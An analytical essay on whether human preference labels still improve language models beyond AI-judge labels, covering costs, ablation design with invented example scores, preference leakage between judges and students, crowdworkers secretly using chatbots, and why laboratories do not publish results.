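Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage that rivals can't easily copy. He is an informed practitioner who is first author of the Tülu 3 paper and describes the market for human data in detail. But his claim is about what companies believe, and he cites no laboratory's results to support it. He also acknowledges that no study has focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks.

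In his view, synthetic data has replaced human data unevenly. Models now write most example answers for SFT, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because few people can write better ones in the quantities needed. AI judges do much of the scoring in evaluations, but people still have to create the tests and establish the correct answers. Preference data falls between these cases. In academic work, AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the companies still value the human ones.

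The companies may know of benefits from human labels that academic tests don't measure. For example, the labels might give a developer finer control over a product or a model's personality. Lambert mentions both possibilities and says that nobody has studied them.

But companies could also value human labels that add very little. Human preference data is hard to copy partly because collecting it requires a good relationship with a vendor, detailed instructions and a training team that can use each batch as it arrives. That difficulty doesn't show that the data makes the model much better. A company that doesn't know whether its human labels help may also keep buying them, because it would rather waste some money than drop them and discover after a release that they mattered.

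Habit may also play a part. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 stages. Lambert writes that models of that time, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were not reliable enough to generate or supervise training data, and that the ability to judge answers well emerged with GPT-4. Heavy human labelling made sense when models judged answers poorly, but that choice is weak evidence of what the same labels would add to a 2026 model's judgments.

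Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations eventually to add human feedback. The budget experiments partly support this view, since human data overtook synthetic data only at the largest budget, if at all. However, Banerjee and colleagues found that simple mixtures usually did worse than the better source alone, so a company that can afford both still has to work out how to combine them.

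### What can spending show?

Companies publish little about their labels, and knowing what they spend on them wouldn't reveal the mix, because prices vary so much. Lambert's example of a smaller contract, at about $500,000, would buy 500,000 human comparisons at $1 each or 50,000 at $10 each. At his price of less than a cent per AI label, the same money would buy at least 50 million.

Because human labels cost so much more than AI labels, people can account for most of a developer's spending on labels but few of the labels themselves. If a developer spends $500,000 on 50,000 human comparisons and $50,000 on 5 million AI labels, people account for 91 percent of the money and 1 percent of the labels. Neither percentage measures how much the human labels add. In *RLTHF*, that depended heavily on which pairs people labelled.

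Companies don't train their final models on all the labels they buy. Teams usually aim to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract. An inexperienced team may miss that target and have to keep collecting labels for answers from models it doesn't trust. If a buyer discards half the labels from the first three weeks, it loses a quarter of the data and pays a third more for each label it keeps. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they didn't use in their final models.

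Vendors' revenue is an even less direct measure. Lambert says vendors have trouble organising enough skilled people to meet demand, so higher revenue could reflect higher prices rather than more labels sold. They often discount the first batches to attract buyers, which makes early sales a poor guide to the usual price. Public customer lists can also mislead, since some vendors have named companies that never worked with them.

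Money spent on human data also pays for many things besides preferences. Lambert lists writing prompts for post-training and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do as two other main uses of human data today. Anthropic's crowdworkers spend part of their time on safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Even if Anthropic published its crowdworker budget, an outsider couldn't tell how much of it paid for choosing between answers.

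Payments for expert knowledge are especially hard to classify when the knowledge reaches the model through a rubric. In one template that Lambert reproduces, a language model receives a science question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for judging other answers. For a question about energy in a closed system, an essential criterion might be that the answer says total mechanical energy stays the same, with a weight of up to 5. Failing to mention that the calculation ignores friction might be a pitfall, with a weight of −1 or −2.

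If a developer paid a physicist to write the reference answer, the physicist's expertise affects every score the AI judge gives on that question. The payment was not for human preference feedback, because the physicist never compared two answers.

Regular purchases of human preference labels also don't show how much the labels improve a model. If labels work best on answers from the model in training, as Lambert believes, a developer needs new ones for each model and could spend the same amount every year just to preserve a small improvement.

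## Why can outsiders not isolate the human contribution?

Measuring what human labels add requires training the same model with and without them. A frontier laboratory could do this, and an outsider could do it on a smaller scale. But many of the models and judges available to outsiders have already learned from human preferences, which can hide most of the human contribution.

### The ideal experiment

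The experiment would start from one checkpoint, a copy of a frontier model saved after supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training. The model writes two answers to each of many thousands of prompts. People label every pair, and an LLM judge separately labels the same pairs. The researchers then train four versions, or arms, that differ only in their labels. The scores here are invented.

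| Labels used | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 50 |
| Human only | 56 |
| AI only | 60 |
| Both | 61 |

With these figures, human labels add 6 points to a model trained without AI labels but only 1 point to a model trained with them. The AI judge's labels already contain most of what people know about the answers.

Researchers should also tune each arm equally, trying the same number of settings in each and keeping the best, because noisy labels may work best with gentler training. Using identical settings is simpler but can favour one source. Banerjee and colleagues used the same settings in every run. Olmo got worse as its synthetic data grew, and different settings might have prevented this.

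Repeated runs are necessary because training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. By the same calculation as for ratings earlier, the researchers would need about 16 runs per arm to detect a 1-point difference reliably. With only two runs per arm, as Banerjee and colleagues used, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more.

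Finally, people compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers report each skill separately. If human labels raised the writing score by 4 points and lowered the coding score by 2, the average would rise by 1 and hide both effects. Human evaluators may share the annotators' weaknesses, such as trusting confident answers, which would favour the models trained on human labels. The researchers should therefore check facts and run code as well as ask people which answers they prefer.

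An outsider can hire evaluators and, with enough money, annotators. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to finished models, not to checkpoints from before preference training. These companies also keep their labelling instructions private, and Lambert says in his lecture on preference data that people outside a laboratory normally never see them. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a copy.

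Computing power also limits outsiders. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 hours of processor time on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even though they trained only a small set of added parameters.

### A judge that has already learned from people

Even an outsider who obtained the checkpoint would need a judge to produce the AI labels, and most capable judges are finished assistants that have already had preference training. The next set of invented scores shows why this matters.

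| Source of labels | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Judge never trained on human preferences | 54 |
| Judge trained on human preferences | 60 |
| The second judge plus new human labels | 61 |

Human labels directly add 1 point (61 − 60). Their total contribution is 7 points (61 − 54), because earlier human labels improved the judge, which added the other 6 points. An outsider who can use only the second judge sees only the direct 1-point gain and may wrongly conclude that human preferences hardly matter.

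Which figure matters depends on the question. A company that already owns the second judge and is considering another labelling contract needs to know the direct contribution. The total contribution matters for determining whether developers could have reached the same result without any human preference labels.

The total gain doesn't divide neatly between the judge and the new labels. Suppose the first judge plus the new human labels would score 59. The new labels then add 5 points with the first judge but only 1 with the second. Improving the judge adds 6 points without the new labels and 2 with them. The total is 7 in either order, but a researcher who makes the changes one at a time will give more credit to whichever comes first.

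The total contribution can also be smaller than the direct one. If a judge that had never learned from human preferences would have produced a score of 62, the total would be −1, and the new labels would only partly offset the harm from earlier ones. This could happen if the judge had learned from the earlier labels to reward length or flattery.

An outsider could try to build the missing judge from an open pre-trained model. That model would probably be a worse judge for reasons unrelated to human preferences, such as its size or its lack of training in following instructions. If labels from this judge led to a score of 52, the 9-point gap to 61 would reflect both the missing human preferences and the judge's other weaknesses.

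Human labels can influence a judge that was never trained on them. Lee and colleagues, for example, used human labels to choose the prompts for their AI labeller. Researchers also commonly check judges by their agreement with people, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that this can pass on flaws in the human labels. If annotators had no real opinion and just picked an answer, a judge's agreement with them does not show that it recognises good answers.

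### Evaluators that share the judge's tastes

Outsiders often use a language model to score their results because skilled human evaluators are expensive. If the scoring model has similar preferences to the judge that supplied the AI labels, it will tend to favour the model trained on those labels.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this bias. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of a smaller student model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, they calculated

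leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − win rate from the other judge) / (sum of the two win rates)

and averaged the result over the two students in a comparison. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 62 percent and Gemini gave that student 38 percent, the leakage would be 24 percent. With Mistral 7B as the student, the measured figure for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias doesn't affect every pair of judges.

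In a further test, closer to the experiment described here, the students first learned from example answers written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then labelled pairs of answers for DPO, so the students learned from each judge's choices instead of imitating its writing. Leakage fell to 5.2 percent. At that level, two equally good students would each appear to win about 52.6 to 47.4 when its own judge scored it.

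An error of 2.6 points could reverse a close comparison between human and AI labels. The error would probably be smaller in a comparison between AI labels alone and AI and human labels together, because the judge's labels influence both models. But the direct human contribution in the invented example is only 1 point, so even a smaller error could hide it.

Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on programming and writing. Human labels also seem most likely to add something on writing, so the evaluator's bias may be larger where an outsider most needs an accurate result.

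Using a less closely related evaluator reduces leakage. Leakage averaged 8.9 percent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had taught, and 2.8 percent when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. However, an older evaluator may also be worse at telling good answers from bad. Outsiders also can't always tell which models are related, because developers often don't disclose what they trained on.

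### Open models that learned from closed ones

Outsiders would naturally run the experiment on open models, but many of these were trained on answers from closed models. If people shaped a closed model's behaviour, some of that influence may be in the open model before the experiment begins.

Suppose a model that was not distilled from another model scores 55 after training on AI labels alone and 59 after training on both AI and human labels. A distilled model might score 58 after training on AI labels alone, because it has already copied good behavior from its teacher, and also reach 59 with both. An outsider using the distilled model would measure a human contribution of 1 point, instead of the 4 points measured with the first model.

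In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a large model's preferences carried through more than one round of training. They trained Mistral on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, had the resulting models write new answers, and trained fresh copies of Mistral on those. The fresh copies were not trained on any answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini, but leakage was still 19.3 percent when the new answers used the original prompts and 22.3 percent when they used different ones. That is nearly as high as the 23.6 percent for models trained directly on the large models' answers.

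The experiment used only one pair of teachers and tracked their preferences regardless of source, so it doesn't show how much of what they passed on came from human preferences. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an open model is free of human preference feedback just because its own developer bought none.

Li and colleagues started from a pre-trained model because this reduces the problem. It may not eliminate the problem, since a recent model was probably trained on many chatbot answers that people posted online. An outsider would also struggle to use documentation to identify models that haven't learned from other models. When Li and colleagues looked for real cases of one model learning from another, they found few that developers had publicly documented.

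### Annotators who use language models

Some of the labels attributed to humans may come from AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers for $1 each. The researchers trained a detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from an earlier study. It classified 15 of the 46 new summaries (33 percent) as machine-written at a strict threshold and 21 (46 percent) at a looser one. As a check, the researchers looked at the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, and the detector had classified all five as human.

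The sample was small, but a follow-up with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform mainly for research, gave a similar result. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that 33 to 35 percent of those summaries were synthetic.

Newer figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific of using a language model for at least one written answer, and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI, they found no sign of it. They could not confirm any individual case, and inferred use mostly from signs such as copying and pasting.

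All three studies measured writing. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so annotators have less reason to ask a chatbot, but they also leave no text to examine. Accounts from paid AI trainers suggest that chatbot use extends to their work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, describes one worker who at first used a language model to check her work for mistakes and eventually passed everything through one.

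Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. An internal document tells the people who review contractors' work not to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for signs such as repetitive wording or very fast work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published an estimate of how many supposedly human preference labels come from a chatbot.

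Such copying could have a large effect on an experiment. In the earlier worked example, the judge agreed with a single annotator on 63 percent of pairs and disagreed on 37 percent. If a third of annotators secretly copied the judge, disagreement would fall to about 25 percent. Human labels can add something only where they differ from the judge's, so the experiment would underestimate what annotators' own labels could add.

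Some labels are worse than copied ones. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A laboratory can catch some of these bad labels by giving the same pair to several people or inserting pairs with known answers. An outsider who downloads the finished dataset can't observe how the annotators worked.

### The rest of training

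Even honest labels lose value as the model's answers change, a problem that Lee and colleagues call reward-model "staleness". A laboratory can collect new labels on the current model's answers, but public human datasets contain answers from other models. An outsider who compares these datasets with new AI labels therefore puts the human labels at a disadvantage.

The ideal experiment makes the comparison fair by fixing the prompts and answers, but this leaves out the advantage that a developer can cheaply replace AI labels after every round. An outsider who could afford to replace human labels as often might still not get them in time, because Lambert writes that vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers and that a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly.

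Preference training is also rarely the last step. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may follow, and it can strengthen or undo what the model learned from human labels. Suppose human labels add 3 points to a model's writing score, and later training on mathematics reduces that gain to 1. An experiment that stopped after preference training would miss the reduction and overstate the gain in the finished model. The gain could also grow during later training, if clearer writing helped the model reason through problems. To measure the effect on the finished model, researchers would have to repeat every later stage for each version of the model they compare, using the laboratory's own problems and settings.

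An outsider can run all the stages on a small open model, but the results may not hold for a large one. Banerjee and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to systems built on proprietary frontier models. A larger model might need fewer human labels because it learned more in pre-training. But it might also make subtler mistakes that only experts notice, which would make expert labels more valuable. Model size also affects the measurement. Li and colleagues found the most leakage in the smallest students they tested.

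### What outsiders can use instead

If a company says that a new model had more human feedback than the last, outsiders can compare the two. The comparison shows what changed for users but not why, because successive models usually differ in many other ways. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined changes whose effects outsiders can't separate, even with the company's two postmortems.

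**Leaks.** *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) revealed from internal documents that OpenAI pays people to read real ChatGPT conversations so that it can improve its models. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, hundreds of contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then criticise several answers and rate them from one to seven. They aim to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and more restrained, with fewer emojis.

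This is good evidence that OpenAI still collects human judgments of answers, and it shows what some of them are for. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI uses the ratings to train a reward model, test finished models or help write instructions for an AI judge. The documents also don't name the model involved, as The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out.

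The Insider reports that one reviewer earned more than $50 an hour. If 300 people worked 20 hours a week at that rate and finished six conversations an hour, they would rate 36,000 conversations a week and earn about $300,000. Like other spending figures, these totals wouldn't show how much the ratings improve the model.

People inside a laboratory may have seen an ablation, so a specific remark from one of them could be the best evidence available. They would need to say what the researchers removed, which judge they kept and what they measured. General praise for human data is much weaker evidence. Mercor's spokesperson told Cox that its experts' judgement is "essential to the ongoing advancement of AI", but Mercor sells that judgement, and the phrase could include writing prompts and tests as well as choosing between answers. Annotators can't tell how much their ratings contribute. The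 contractor who sabotaged the ratings wasn't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

Outsiders can send a model thousands of prompts through its API and record the answers. They can then measure how often it flatters users, or how closely its choices match those of a chosen group of people. A model's text can also carry traces of the teacher model it learned from. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier that correctly identified which of three teachers had trained a student in 82 percent of cases, while the large models mostly did no better than chance at identifying their own students.

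Different kinds of feedback can produce the same behaviour. A model that corrects users politely may have learned this from human annotators, from an AI judge with a written rule, or from another model's examples. Even if outsiders can identify that other model, they still need to know how it learned the behaviour.

Where a company lets customers fine-tune its model, an outsider could train the finished model further on human labels. A large improvement would show that human labels could still add something. No improvement would be hard to interpret, because the labels might be useless or the company might already have used similar ones. A company can also update its model in the middle of an experiment, which is partly why Banerjee and colleagues avoided proprietary models.

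### Why don't the laboratories publish the answer?

Companies could publish the result of an ablation without releasing any labels. There are several plausible reasons why they don't, but some are better supported than others.

| Possible reason | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Lambert writes that vendors' default terms often prohibit releasing data | That any contract forbids publishing the result of an experiment |
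| Secrecy | Lambert reports that laboratories see human preference data as a competitive advantage | That this is why they don't publish ablations |
| Cost | Human labels are expensive, and teams discard many of them | That laboratories consider the extra training runs too expensive |
| Privacy | OpenAI's contractors read real users' conversations | That privacy prevents publication of overall results |
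| Embarrassment | No direct evidence | That a very small or very large human contribution would be awkward to admit |

Confidentiality also extends to the workers. The contractors who spoke to Cox stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* withholds the name of a woman who worked on a contract for a leading laboratory, because her own contract had confidentiality clauses. These rules make leaks rarer and harder to check, but they don't stop the laboratory itself from reporting a number.

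Secrecy seems a stronger explanation than contract terms. Publishing the human contribution would help rivals decide whether to pay for human feedback, since they could skip it if it added 1 point but would want it if it added 7. Cost is a convincing explanation if the effect is small, because detecting it would take many runs. At 16 runs per arm, comparing AI labels alone with AI and human labels together would take 32 post-training runs for a single model. Cost is a weaker explanation if the effect is large, because a company could detect it with a few runs.

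### Do the laboratories know?

Companies may not have isolated the human contribution themselves. They train models to release them, and a team whose scores rise after adding a batch of human labels has little reason to use more computing power to test whether AI labels would have done as well. During a labelling contract, teams look for gains by comparing the model before and after a batch, and this comparison can show a gain even when cheaper labels would have worked equally well.

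Laboratories probably know more than outsiders about the direct contribution of human labels. They have the checkpoints, the judges and the labels, so they can leave out a batch of labels and repeat part of the training. Even a rough test would show whether human labels add about 10 points to a particular skill or close to nothing.

Laboratories are much less likely to know the total contribution of human preference feedback. To measure it, a laboratory would need a judge model as capable as its present one that had never learned from human preferences. Removing this year's human labels would not be enough if earlier models wrote some of the judge's training examples, people chose which of those models to keep, and the laboratory tuned the judge's instructions until it agreed with annotators. The laboratory would have to rebuild several generations of its models without that feedback, and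 it may no longer have usable training data for some of them.
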